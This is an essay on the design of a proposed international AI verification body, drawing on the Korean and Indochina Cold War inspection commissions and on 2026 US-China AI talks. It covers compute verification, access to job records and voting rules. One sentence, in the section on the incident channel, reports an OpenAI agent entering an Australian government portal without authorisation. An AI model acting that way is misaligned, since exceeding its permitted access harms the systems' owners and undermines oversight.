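# Should an AI Verification Body Balance American-Aligned, Chinese-Aligned and Nonaligned Members? Lessons from Korea and Indochina

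## What would a bloc-balanced AI verification body be, and what do the United States and China agree on now?

An AI verification body is a proposed international organisation that would check whether states keep agreed limits on artificial intelligence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Neither the body nor the agreement it would verify exists. Discussion tends to start with the United States and China because they lead the field, and a limit on the most advanced systems would have little effect if it bound only one of them.

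The United States and China would each accept limits only if it could check the other. A government that held back while its rival secretly trained larger systems would fall behind in a technology that matters to its economy and armed forces, and it might discover the cheating too late to catch up. When the heads of OpenAI, Tesla and Anthropic called for stricter regulation of advanced AI in September 2026, each government's first reaction was that slowing down would help the other. President Trump dismissed the fears behind such calls as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments softened their tone within weeks.

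Inspectors would not remove the distrust between the United States and China, because neither government would believe a clean report on the other's data centres from inspectors the other had picked. Each would fear that the rival's inspectors might overlook violations or carry home secrets. Dividing the seats between the camps helps against overlooked violations, since each camp then has people on site who can contradict a false report. It does little against spying, and arguably makes it easier by guaranteeing the rival camp access to the site.

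A bloc-balanced body gives each rival camp the same number of seats, with or without members from neither camp. It could be a council of two American-aligned and two Chinese-aligned states, or a council of nine in which each camp holds three seats and nonaligned states hold the other three. "Nonaligned" here means that a state has no formal attachment to either camp, though it may not be neutral in practice. Balanced membership does not determine how many votes a decision needs, and two councils with identical members can behave quite differently if one decides by majority and the other requires every vote.

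### Where politics can enter

Governments can try to steer a verification body through its governing council, its inspectorate or its head, and balance can apply to any of the three. The council consists of states' representatives, who decide on inspections, findings and referrals (sending a suspected violation to a higher authority, such as the UN Security Council). The inspectorate visits sites, examines records and writes reports. The head, a director-general or administrator, hires staff, assigns teams and signs what goes to the council.

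Suppose American satellites spot a large building in western China, with its own power station, that appears in no declaration. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection based on a state's suspicion. The council must approve it or, under some designs, it goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The head of the body picks the team and settles with the host which rooms it may enter and how soon. The inspectors count the machines, read the logs and perhaps disagree about whether a locked hall mattered. They report to the council, which decides whether to call the result a violation. A government with friends at any of these stages can delay the case or weaken it.

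Balance means equal votes on the council and mixed teams in the inspectorate, with as many inspectors from one camp as from the other, so that both camps have seen the same rooms before anyone writes a report. Balance is harder to apply to the head of the body, because that post is usually held by one person. The office can rotate between the camps, go to a citizen of a nonaligned state, or be shared by several people. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the United Nations to replace its Secretary-General with a board of three, one Western, one socialist and one neutral. Soviet negotiators made a similar demand the next year for the organisation that was to police a nuclear test ban. Western governments rejected both proposals.

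Designers can mix these choices. A balanced council can oversee professional staff who answer only to the organisation, or a single neutral head can direct mixed national teams. An argument against balance is often an argument against balance in one part of the body. A divided council may still have an honest report to debate, but a team that cannot agree on what it saw cannot give the council a reliable one.

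### What the inspectors would look at

Most ideas for checking AI limits focus on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would want to know how many AI chips a state has, where they are, and the size of the state's training runs, the long computations that produce new models. They would also want to know what the chips in a given data centre are doing, since the same chips can train a new model, serve an old one to customers or forecast the weather.

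The total number of operations in a training run is C = N × s × u × t, where N is the number of chips, s the operations each can perform in a second, u the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a data centre with 100,000 such chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 3 × 10²⁶ at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

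Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement capped any single run at 10²⁶ operations. A site with fewer than about 12,800 such chips could not break the cap in ninety days even at full speed, so an inspector who returned every ninety days could largely confirm compliance by counting chips. A site with 100,000 chips could break the cap in under twelve days, so counting chips would not show whether it had complied. The sites that matter most would therefore need the most intrusive checks, with inspectors using job records, power consumption or traffic between the chips to find out what the machines did.

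They are also the sites that companies and armies most want to keep closed. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the product. Job records can reveal training methods that took a company years to develop, as well as its customers' business. The same buildings may house military or intelligence work, and a visitor who learns a site's layout, power supply and security routines knows much of what a saboteur would need.

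Even counting chips is sensitive, because the United States restricts which ones China can buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules again that Monday, including for overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Inspectors would therefore need to count some chips in third countries. American officials could use a complete register of the chips in China to find gaps in their export controls, so the Chinese government has good reason not to supply one. Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models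 that attackers use in cyberattacks. An official who believes that will not readily admit Chinese inspectors to those laboratories.

### Three Cold War commissions

Rival camps have divided the seats on supervisory bodies before. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of 1953 (the Korean commission) supervised the armistice's ban on bringing troop and weapon reinforcements into Korea. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Three International Commissions for Supervision and Control supervised the 1954 ceasefires in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each with India as chair and Canada and Poland as the other members. The International Commission of Control and Supervision of 1973 supervised the ceasefire in Vietnam under the Paris peace agreement, with Canada (later Iran), Indonesia,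 Hungary and Poland as members.

The commissions resemble a bloc-balanced AI body more in their membership than in their work. They watched for soldiers and weapons in small countries that the large powers were fighting over or arming, and none of them inspected American, Soviet or Chinese territory. An AI body would have to work inside the United States and China, on equipment whose use nobody can determine by looking at it.

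### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of accidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have not agreed to allow any inspections.

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not cover chip export controls. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue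 on AI* (2026).

Trump then received Xi at the White House, and each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agree to set up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November 2026, and to have a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has a nearly identical AI passage, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, but it uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and sets the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. Neither difference is likely to matter.

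China's commerce ministry also counted the AI dialogue among ten outcomes of the trade negotiations, alongside tariff cuts and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement to 10 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*). This gives the dialogue a regular venue but also ties its future to that of a tariff truce.

The November round was supposed to fill in the details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), from 玉渊谭天, a commentary channel with links to China's state broadcaster, gives one account of what Chinese participants wanted from it. A person involved on the Chinese side told the channel that time had been very short in September, so concrete questions would have to wait. The channel expected the two sides to work out what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.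 It also expected them to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if it fails to. The channel wanted more countries to have a voice as well. Consequences for failing to report would be a step towards enforcement, but the channel did not explain how one government would discover that the other had not reported an incident.

On 11 November, Bessent said that work on a new round of AI talks had begun and that the United States and China were building a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

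It is unclear whether the round took place and, if so, what it produced. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still had a caption listing the round as scheduled for that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI. His wording, as reported by AsiaOne, was inconsistent. In one sentence he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but elsewhere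 he limited the rule to "major" military actions and operations. The second commitment is much narrower, because it would allow a single drone to pick its own target. He also mentioned other safeguards without naming them. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Such a promise would be hard to verify, even with inspectors. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a machine order it. To check, an outsider would need access to command systems and their records, which are among the things armed forces guard most closely.

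The incident channel is easier to build, but it isn't verification either, because it carries only what a government chooses to report. It might cover events like the one in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of something worse and its government kept silent, the September texts would give the other side no right to inspect.

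## How did evenly split inspection work in Korea?

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea but left two armies facing each other. Each command feared that the other would use the pause to rebuild, so the signatories froze the size of both forces. Paragraph 13(c) of the *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (World and Japan Database, 1953) banned troop reinforcements but let commanders swap soldiers man for man, with up to 35,000 arrivals a month on each side. Paragraph 13(d) banned weapons reinforcements but allowed destroyed, worn-out or spent aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition to be replaced piece for piece with items "of the same effectiveness and the same type". Replacements had to come through five named ports of entry on each side, and each command had to report them.

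The limits on troops and weapons had gaps from the start. Any number of soldiers could come for "temporary duty". The Korea scholar Jonsson (2009), following a Swiss officer who served there, notes in *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* that the ban on new weapons did not cover munitions made inside Korea. A cap on AI chips that covered only imports would leave the same gap in any country with its own chip factories.

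The Korean commission's four members, two chosen by each side, took turns presiding, and none had a casting vote. A country counted as neutral if its combat troops had stayed out of the war. Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified although they were Soviet allies, as did Sweden, although it had sent the southern side a field hospital. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic papers, describes each pair as representing the side that chose it.

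The Korean commission had twenty inspection teams, each with at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams sat at the ports of entry, and ten mobile teams waited near the truce village of Panmunjom for reports of violations elsewhere. A team could split into groups of two, but each group had to include an officer from each camp. Team reports went through the Korean commission to the Military Armistice Commission, where the warring commands met with five officers each. That body had no chairman and had to settle violations "through negotiations". An officer who disagreed with his team could send in his own report, but only for information. The Military Armistice Commission could take no final action on a team's report until the Korean commission had evaluated it.

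A two-two split could therefore stop a case when the commission decided whether to send a team, when the team wrote its report, or when the commission evaluated the report. A case that passed all three stages would go to a body in which the accused side held half the seats.

The terms for challenge inspections were more generous on paper. Either side's senior officer could ask for an inspection wherever someone had reported a violation outside the demilitarised zone, and the commission was to investigate "without delay". The text contained no mention of a vote, but in practice the commission treated each request as a proposal that needed a majority, as Sweden's representative, Sohlman, told a UN committee in December 1954 (UN General Assembly, *The Korean question*, 1954).

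### Inspection by appointment

During the armistice talks, the UN Command had asked for neutral teams with the right to go anywhere in Korea at any time, by land or air. The northern negotiators refused, and the two sides settled for the ten ports, with each side choosing its own five.

The four countries had equal votes but sent delegations of different sizes. Sweden sent 75 people, while Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 each because they wanted to run their own supplies and communications. The Swedes and Swiss got both from the armies they were inspecting. An account in Jonsson's book puts the Swiss at 81, though *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) had put them at 96. The Czechoslovak contingent began at 384 and was cut by 84 at China's insistence, according to *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (Hays and Polišenská, 2018).

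The inspectors saw little in the north. Paul Wakker, head of the Swiss delegation, wrote in his final report that checks at railway stations required two hours' notice. The station was usually empty when the team arrived. If a train was there and the Swiss or Swedes asked to look inside, the Czechoslovak and Polish officers refused because the stationmaster had told them it carried no military equipment. The inspectors could hear heavy rail traffic before and after these visits.

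At Manpo, trains from China crossed the border bridge and then ran through a looping tunnel before reaching the station where the team was waiting. Paul Mohn, a Swedish major general on the commission, thought the northern side could freely reload them on the way. At Chongjin, Swedish officers saw large Czech or East German boxes, but the Polish and Czechoslovak members would not inspect the railway station because it was not on the border. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953 and found boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another.

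Most of these witnesses came from the two countries that the UN Command had picked, so a Polish diary might describe the empty stations differently. But the witnesses' accounts agree, and Jonsson found no dispute in the literature that real inspection in the north was impossible.

### The jets at Uiju

Soon after the armistice, the UN Command received intelligence that North Korea was bringing in jet fighters from China, hidden in transport containers. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked the commission to send a mobile team to the airfield at Uiju, just south of the Yalu river, the border with China. Jonsson gives an almost day-by-day account of the case.

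The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have moved aircraft in that way and refused to send a team. They argued that a side could turn down a mobile inspection on its own territory, though the armistice gave it no such right. They also complained of a formal mistake in the request, and the commission had to check the original wording before dismissing the complaint. Eight inspectors and their assistants reached the airfield on 15 October, three days after the request.

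Once there, the Swedes and Swiss wanted to see the whole airfield and find out whether its aircraft dated from the war or had arrived since. The Poles and Czechoslovaks asked the commander only to see the containers in the airfield buildings. He assured the team that no aircraft or parts had come in since 27 July. On the 25-minute tour that followed, the Swedes and Swiss saw well-camouflaged jets and propeller planes. When they asked for a closer look, they were told that the planes were military secrets. The log book, which would have shown when each plane had come and from where, was secret too. The commander also kept them out of the southern part of the airfield, behind a hill.

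After five days of quarrelling, the team inspected the whole airfield on 21 October, but it did not have the log book, look closely at any plane or open any containers. It found nothing and returned to Panmunjom on 28 October.

The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the fighters had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss refused to sign, arguing that only the log book could clear North Korea. The Poles and Czechoslovaks replied that the log book was irrelevant because the allegation had concerned containers. The commission sent no report. Jonsson adds, puzzlingly, that the members had jointly concluded that there was no violation. If so, they failed to agree on a report even though they agreed on the result.

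The inspectors at Uiju found the aircraft, but they could not establish when the aircraft had arrived because the host would not show them the log book. In a data centre, the job records would serve the same purpose as the log book.

One Swiss officer later thought the visit had taught the northern command how attentive the Swedes and Swiss were, and that nothing similar happened again. The UN Command disagreed and went on to allege that new jets were arriving at nine northern airfields. The South Korean government, citing defectors, reported 300 MiGs. In March 1955 *Time* magazine, citing American intelligence, reported more than 400 aircraft, at least 150 of them MiG-15s. The commission never produced its own figure.

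### Tied votes and rival reports

Between 29 November 1953 and 12 February 1954, the Polish and Czechoslovak members turned down six UN Command requests for mobile inspections in the north. The Polish member argued that the UN Command was turning the commission into one of its affiliates. On 12 February the northern command told the commission that it would admit no more investigations "based on defamatory accusations". Five days later Mohn asked his colleagues whether a side now had to admit a violation before anyone could investigate it.

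Investigations in the south were easier to start. In August 1953 the northern side accused the UN Command of obstructing Red Cross teams in prisoner-of-war camps. The UN Command agreed to an investigation, and three mobile teams left the same day. The Poles and Czechoslovaks found the accusation justified, the Swedes and Swiss did not, and the commission sent two reports to the Military Armistice Commission.

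In September a Swedish officer walking round the harbour at Pusan came across 318 crates containing 106 grenade throwers that the Americans had not reported. An inquiry requested by the Swedes and Swiss concluded that the weapons had arrived before the armistice. The Poles and Czechoslovaks disputed the date, and again there was no joint report. Although the inspectors had entered the camps and seen the crates, each pair reached the conclusion that suited the side that had chosen it.

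Delay also undermined inspections. When an MP asked in April 1954 about reports of planes and munitions pouring into North Korea, the British minister Selwyn Lloyd replied that the authorities there usually denied facilities for an investigation. He added that investigations took so long that it was not always possible to find out the truth by the end (Hansard, 1954).

On 31 May 1956, General Robert Gard, the UN Command's senior officer on the Military Armistice Commission, complained that the north had submitted 162 reports on combat material against 1,969 from his own side, and that the northern reports still left out aircraft. Jonsson's book makes clear that Gard's count covers the period from the armistice to June 1955, a little under two years. That is about seven northern reports a month against more than 85 southern ones. (A slip in Jonsson's earlier article makes it look as if the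 armistice took effect in June 1955.)

Gard was arguing for ending the inspections, and his figures cover only what each command chose to declare. The twelve-to-one ratio does not measure smuggling, because the UN Command supplied a large modern army by sea and would have had more to declare anyway. The absence of aircraft from the northern reports is stronger evidence of smuggling, if the American estimates of northern air strength were even roughly right.

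### What the southern side did

The UN Command's record was worse than Gard acknowledged. In November 1953 Grafström found the Command notoriously careless about reporting the combat material it moved in and out, which made its statistics hard for the Swedes and Swiss to evaluate. Another Swedish officer recalled that 80 tons of goods arrived in Pusan every day, so the teams there had to rely on paperwork and random checks.

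On 14 April 1954 the southern side introduced restrictions like those in the north. The teams no longer saw original documents and had to apply before they could inspect. Later that year the US Eighth Army, which was responsible for the inspectors' safety, limited them further to inspecting from a closed helicopter. Fritz Real, then head of the Swiss delegation, described one such trip in February 1956. Dark material covered the helicopter's windows. About 50 metres above the harbour, an American officer opened the door slightly so the inspectors could see the wharves. The helicopter circled for a while and then took them back.

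The Americans had some reason for the restrictions, which followed eight months of obstruction in the north. South Korean hostility to the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors was also dangerous. In August 1954 unknown people fired shots at the Czechoslovak delegation in Pusan. But in 1956 Gard told the northern officers that his side had "fully cooperated" with the inspections, and a team looking through a gap in a helicopter door could hardly have confirmed that.

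American commanders also believed that the inspections let in spies. The Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors received copies of the papers on all imports and exports and on every ship and aircraft that arrived, and Mohn saw Polish officers freely photographing warships in Pusan. In February 1954 the Swiss member complained in the commission that the two delegations were eager to inspect goods with no connection to combat material. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954), the heads of the American armed services, reported that General John Hull, who led the UN Command, was convinced that the two delegations used their large staffs to compile detailed intelligence. Inspectors needed cargo lists and a view of the docks to check for reinforcements, but these would also be useful to a spy.

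The Swedes and Swiss did not always do what the Americans wanted. The commission read "the same type" in paragraph 13(d) to mean that a replacement aircraft must match the old one in type, model, series and even sub-number. Hull warned that this would eventually reduce his air power to impotence, since he could not bring in newer planes as the old ones wore out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the Swiss and Swedish members supported the strict reading, "possibly through lack of technical understanding of combat aviation". The reading was fair to the text, but it hurt the side that had nominated the Swedes and Swiss. According to the Swiss archive Dodis (1954), which summarises a letter of May 1954, the two countries' members also supported the "widest latitude" for teams to check all movements of material through the ports, a rule that would have bound both commands.

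Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect a dispute like the one over aircraft. If a state may replace worn-out chips only with chips of the same effectiveness, the dispute will start as soon as the manufacturer stops making the old model.

### Was it the votes or the access?

In a speech to the UN in December 1954, Sohlman gave two explanations for the deficiencies in inspection. The commission had four members, so it could do nothing when they split two against two. It also had too little to inspect. Three of the five northern ports were inactive, and four railways crossed from China at points where the armistice allowed no permanent team. He said the Swedish government, on behalf of its officers, disclaimed all responsibility for the deficiencies.

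Grafström wrote in 1953 that if either party wanted to traffic in combat material, the commission could not prevent it north or south of the 38th parallel. He estimated that effective control would take at least "one hundred or so" inspection sites on both sides, but the armistice provided five on each. If he meant a hundred on each side, the commission would have needed 800 officers at fixed posts, at four per site, instead of the 40 it had.

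The fixed posts suggest that access was a more basic problem than the even split. North Korea could use a railway that had no inspectors, regardless of what the Poles and Czechoslovaks thought. Four Swedish inspectors would have seen the same empty platforms at Sinuiju as two Swedes and two Poles, though they might have opened more wagons. In the south, the UN Command had no allied members to vote inspections down, yet in April 1954 it shut the teams out about as effectively as the northern command had.

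Membership mattered more for the mobile teams, which were supposed to make up for the small number of ports. Polish and Czechoslovak votes blocked six of these teams in eleven weeks. A fifth member with a casting vote might have sent them out, but it could not have made the northern command let them in. When the commission did send a team to Uiju, the commander still withheld the log book. Tied votes blocked mobile inspections and kept the commission from stating findings, but even an undivided commission would have needed the host's cooperation.

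A ruling by the commission that North Korea had refused inspectors entry to a specific airfield on a specific day would have helped the Americans, even if nobody ever learned what was there. In February 1955 the Department of the Army (1955) asked Hull for a "fully documented case on Communist violations" that the American government could publish. The commission had been in Korea for eighteen months by then and had given the Americans nothing they could use.

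An AI verification body might have less difficulty with the number of sites. Inspectors in Korea had to watch ports, railways, airstrips and a long land border, whereas few data centres are large enough for the biggest training runs. But an AI body would still face the problem inspectors had at Uiju of getting access to the records inside a site.

### How the inspections ended

In April 1954 the Swiss and Swedish governments asked Washington and Beijing whether the commission might be dissolved, since it could not do its job. Washington was keen, and that November American officials proposed a way to bring this about to their Korean War allies, as the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices* (1954) describes. Sweden and Switzerland would pull their inspectors back to the demilitarised zone, and the teams would then stop working because the armistice required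 equal numbers from both camps. The equal-numbers rule, which had already given the northern side's nominees a veto, also gave one to the southern side's nominees.

Neither government would leave under American pressure, because both feared trouble with China and the Soviet Union. In early 1955 Hull wanted to dissolve the commission and scrap the limits on reinforcement, by unilateral declaration if necessary. The Defense Department supported him. The Department of the Army told him that the State Department thought this politically and legally unwise, because the Americans had concluded the armistice on behalf of the UN after consulting fifteen other governments. Instead, the commission shrank. Its teams left two ports on each side in September 1955, and it increasingly just compared the figures that the two commands supplied.

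In March 1956 Sweden proposed temporarily withdrawing the remaining port teams and letting the commission send out mobile teams on its own initiative. This might have given the commission the power it most lacked, but nothing came of the idea. On 31 May Gard announced that the UN Command was suspending the armistice's inspection provisions in the south. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Command's report to the United Nations, the Command later defended the suspension as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, and Jonsson counts the suspension as a violation.

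The commission agreed unanimously on 5 June to withdraw its teams provisionally. The UN Command's suspension took effect on 9 June, and by 12 June the last inspectors had returned to Panmunjom from both North and South Korea. The Swiss delegation fell from 96 people to 14.

Paragraph 13(d) remained in force for another year, without inspectors. The South Korean historian Kim Bo-Young argues that the UN Command had ended the inspections to prepare for bringing in weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The sequence of events fits this argument. In May 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would send atomic warheads to South Korea. On 21 June the UN Command suspended 13(d), saying the suspension would last until the north had shown that it would observe the armistice and the military balance had been restored. Nuclear-armed missiles and artillery reached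 South Korea in January 1958.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to condemn the suspension as a violation and a threat to peace. The Swedes and Swiss replied that this was outside its mandate and that it could not act unless its members agreed. The commission took no position. Both sides kept it in existence, but from July 1957 it evaluated only the commands' reports on troop arrivals and departures.

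## Did a neutral chair do better in Indochina?

By July 1954 the Korean commission had been splitting two against two for almost a year. The diplomats negotiating an end to France's war in Indochina at Geneva that summer gave their new commissions three members instead of four: Canada from the Western camp, Poland from the Soviet camp, and nonaligned India as chair. India's vote could break ties between the other two. Over eleven years, the commission for Vietnam, the most contested of the three countries, made findings against both North and South. But neither changed course because of a finding, and the inspectors had about as much trouble gaining access as their colleagues in Korea.

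### The rules for Vietnam

The ceasefire of 20 July drew a provisional line near the 17th parallel. Within 300 days, French Union forces had to move south of it, and the People's Army of Vietnam, the army of Ho Chi Minh's communist-led Viet Minh, had to move north. The limits on troops and arms resembled those of the Korean armistice, with seven entry points in each zone instead of five. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (The World and Japan Database, 1954) also banned importing weapons as "unassembled parts for subsequent assembly", which is how the UN Command thought North Korea had got its jets.

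Each inspection team had equal numbers of officers from the three countries and an Indian chair, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*. The commission could open an investigation on its own initiative, a power that Sweden later tried and failed to get for Korea. Local authorities had to produce documents and summon witnesses. The teams could move freely along the frontiers and the demarcation line, but anywhere else they needed the agreement of the army that controlled the area. When a team's members disagreed, Article 38 required the team to send each member's conclusions to the commission.

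Under Article 41 the commission adopted its recommendations by majority vote, and the chairman's vote was decisive if the votes were divided. With three members, that casting vote mattered only when someone abstained. Otherwise two votes carried a recommendation, so India decided the outcome whenever Canada and Poland disagreed, and neither of them could block a recommendation that the other two members supported.

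The members had to agree unanimously on only a few matters. Article 42 required unanimity on violations that might restart the war, namely refusing to move troops as the regroupment plan demanded and sending armed forces into the other side's zone, waters or air space. Proposals to amend the ceasefire and decisions to cut back the members' own work also required it. Even on Article 42 violations, a dissenter could not keep a case from the governments that had attended the Geneva conference, because Article 43 obliged the members, if they split, to send those governments a majority report and one or more minority reports. The members also had to inform those governments whenever anyone hindered their work.

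Several accounts misstate the commission's voting rule. Brendan Kelly's introduction to Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert's *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (2023), a collection of Canadian diplomats' recollections, blames the commission's weakness partly on "the requirement of unanimity for all its major decisions". Schreiber also writes in *The Road to Hell*, a paper for the Canadian Forces College, that most decisions required unanimity. Jasica (1966) states the rule correctly in *Den internasjonale kontrollkommisjonen i Vietnam*, a booklet based on seminars at Oslo's peace research institute.

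The mistake is easy to make, because the Article 42 list covers the charges that mattered most once the fighting resumed. Jasica explains that the commission also had committees for civil freedoms, military operations and legal questions. Their decisions stood only if they were unanimous, and otherwise the matter went to the three heads of delegation. A diplomat who spent his year in committee might well have remembered a unanimity rule. If a veto had paralysed the Vietnam commission, majority voting would seem to be the solution, but the commission already used it for most purposes.

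President Eisenhower also seems to have misread the arrangement. Schreiber quotes him as saying that membership would put Canada "in a position where it can block things", but on most questions Canada could do that only with India's help.

India also held the important administrative posts. Its chief delegate ran the secretariat, with an Indian deputy for administration, a Canadian deputy for operations and a Polish deputy for civil freedoms. In 1955 India had more than a thousand people on the commission's staff, while Canada had 150.

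### The first year

The commission opened its headquarters in Hanoi on 11 August 1954, and for about a year it worked. By Jasica's figures, 126,000 French Union troops moved south and 130,000 people moved north, of whom 87,000 were soldiers and the rest officials, freed prisoners and their families. The armies finished moving on time, and the commission had to step in over only a couple of incidents.

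The handover of Hanoi and the port of Haiphong was harder, because the French thought they could decide for themselves which public installations to take with them. The commission appointed a panel of Indian, Canadian and Polish technicians, who helped settle the disputed items. Hanoi then changed hands in two days, after a week of joint administration, and Haiphong in eight hours. These technicians may have been the most useful inspectors any of the commissions had, but they were working out an inventory for two sides that had already agreed to the handover.

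Both sides also released their prisoners, as Si Taylor, a Canadian diplomat who reached Vietnam in July 1955, recalled in an interview for Lansdowne and colleagues. The parties extended the deadline for civilians to choose their zone to 20 July 1955. Jasica counts 892,876 people who went south and 4,269 who went north, while Kelly puts the southward movement at about 800,000. Taylor and his colleagues thought that at least a million and a half would have gone south if the northern authorities had not obstructed them. They sympathized with the refugees and their figure was a guess, but if it is roughly right, several hundred thousand people were prevented from leaving the north despite the commission's monitoring.

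Kelly attributes the good year to what the two parties wanted. The French were determined to leave a country that was costing them too much, and the Viet Minh saw their departure as the first step towards reunifying Vietnam. Schreiber goes further, quoting Robert Randle, a historian of the Geneva conference, who found that regroupment and withdrawal often took place without adequate supervision. The commanders had decided to comply before the commissions had set up their headquarters and posted their teams.

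On that evidence, the commission deserves credit for smoothing the handovers but less for the troop movements. An AI verification body could have a similar first year. If the United States and China signed a limit that suited them both at the time, the inspectors would report no violations, and nobody would learn much about how the body would handle a government that later changed its mind.

### India in the middle

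The commission had trouble with access within months. Schreiber describes how North Vietnam insisted on 48 hours' notice of inspections, and then on a northern army guide for each team, without whom the inspection did not happen. In September 1954 the commission still thought its teams could move freely throughout Vietnam, but by 21 December the members had settled for a strip ten kilometres wide. Canada had pressed for more, and Poland had supported the north. India had retreated from its initial broad view to a compromise, and the historian Robert Bothwell, whom Schreiber quotes, wrote that "the Indians dithered."

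Taylor spent a year in Hanoi and could not leave the city without permission. He compared life at headquarters to being in prison, though military officers on the teams could travel within their own regions. According to Jasica, liaison officers in the south demanded a day or two's notice, although the commission had allowed them only thirty minutes, and kept teams in their quarters, saying the local police could not protect them.

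Jasica maintains that the teams always had more freedom in the north than in the south, but the Canadians remembered the opposite. His booklet sides with Hanoi throughout, while the Canadians mostly shared the American aim of keeping South Vietnam independent, so he had a reason to dwell on obstruction in the south and they had a reason to dwell on it in the north. The commission's correspondence suggests that both sides obstructed its work. According to the US State Department, the commission wrote to the liaison offices in Saigon and Hanoi in April 1962 to protest at their lack of cooperation with its searches for war material.

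In the south the commission also had a legal problem. France had signed the ceasefire, but its last forces left in the spring of 1956. The South Vietnamese government of Ngo Dinh Diem had never signed and refused to be France's legal successor, though it promised practical cooperation. From then on, the inspectors' work in the south depended on that government's goodwill. Diem also refused to hold the elections that were supposed to reunify Vietnam in July 1956, which left the commission supervising a temporary arrangement with no end date.

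The members from the two camps were not meant to be impartial either. Sherwood Lett, the lawyer and former general who led the first Canadian delegation, had written instructions to maintain "an attitude of judicial impartiality" and also to encourage strong non-communist governments outside the existing communist areas. The first Polish commissioner was friendly and cooperative, which Schreiber attributes to Moscow's telling the Poles to behave "as if they were neutral". The Poles became less cooperative as Cold War tensions rose. The commission's rules had not changed, so the cause must have come from outside it. Canadians who served later had trouble recalling a single Polish vote against North Vietnam, while Canada did vote to censure the south.

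The commission's findings in these years went mostly against the south. Jasica counts 58 breaches of the ban on troop reinforcements and 70 breaches of the ban on new weapons between 1954 and 1960. In one case the commission compared arrivals with departures and found that 2,002 American military personnel had entered South Vietnam by 1958 and 1,243 had left. An AI body might check chips the same way. The commission asked the southern authorities to ensure that the remaining 759 Americans went home at once, but they stayed, and Schreiber reports that more than 2,000 additional advisers arrived between 1956 and 1961.

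Canadian officials found an argument for the Americans. The ceasefire capped foreign forces at their 1954 level without mentioning nationality, and 150,000 French troops had since left, so the Americans could claim to be replacing them. The argument was ingenious, but it defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to stop outside powers from arming the two zones.

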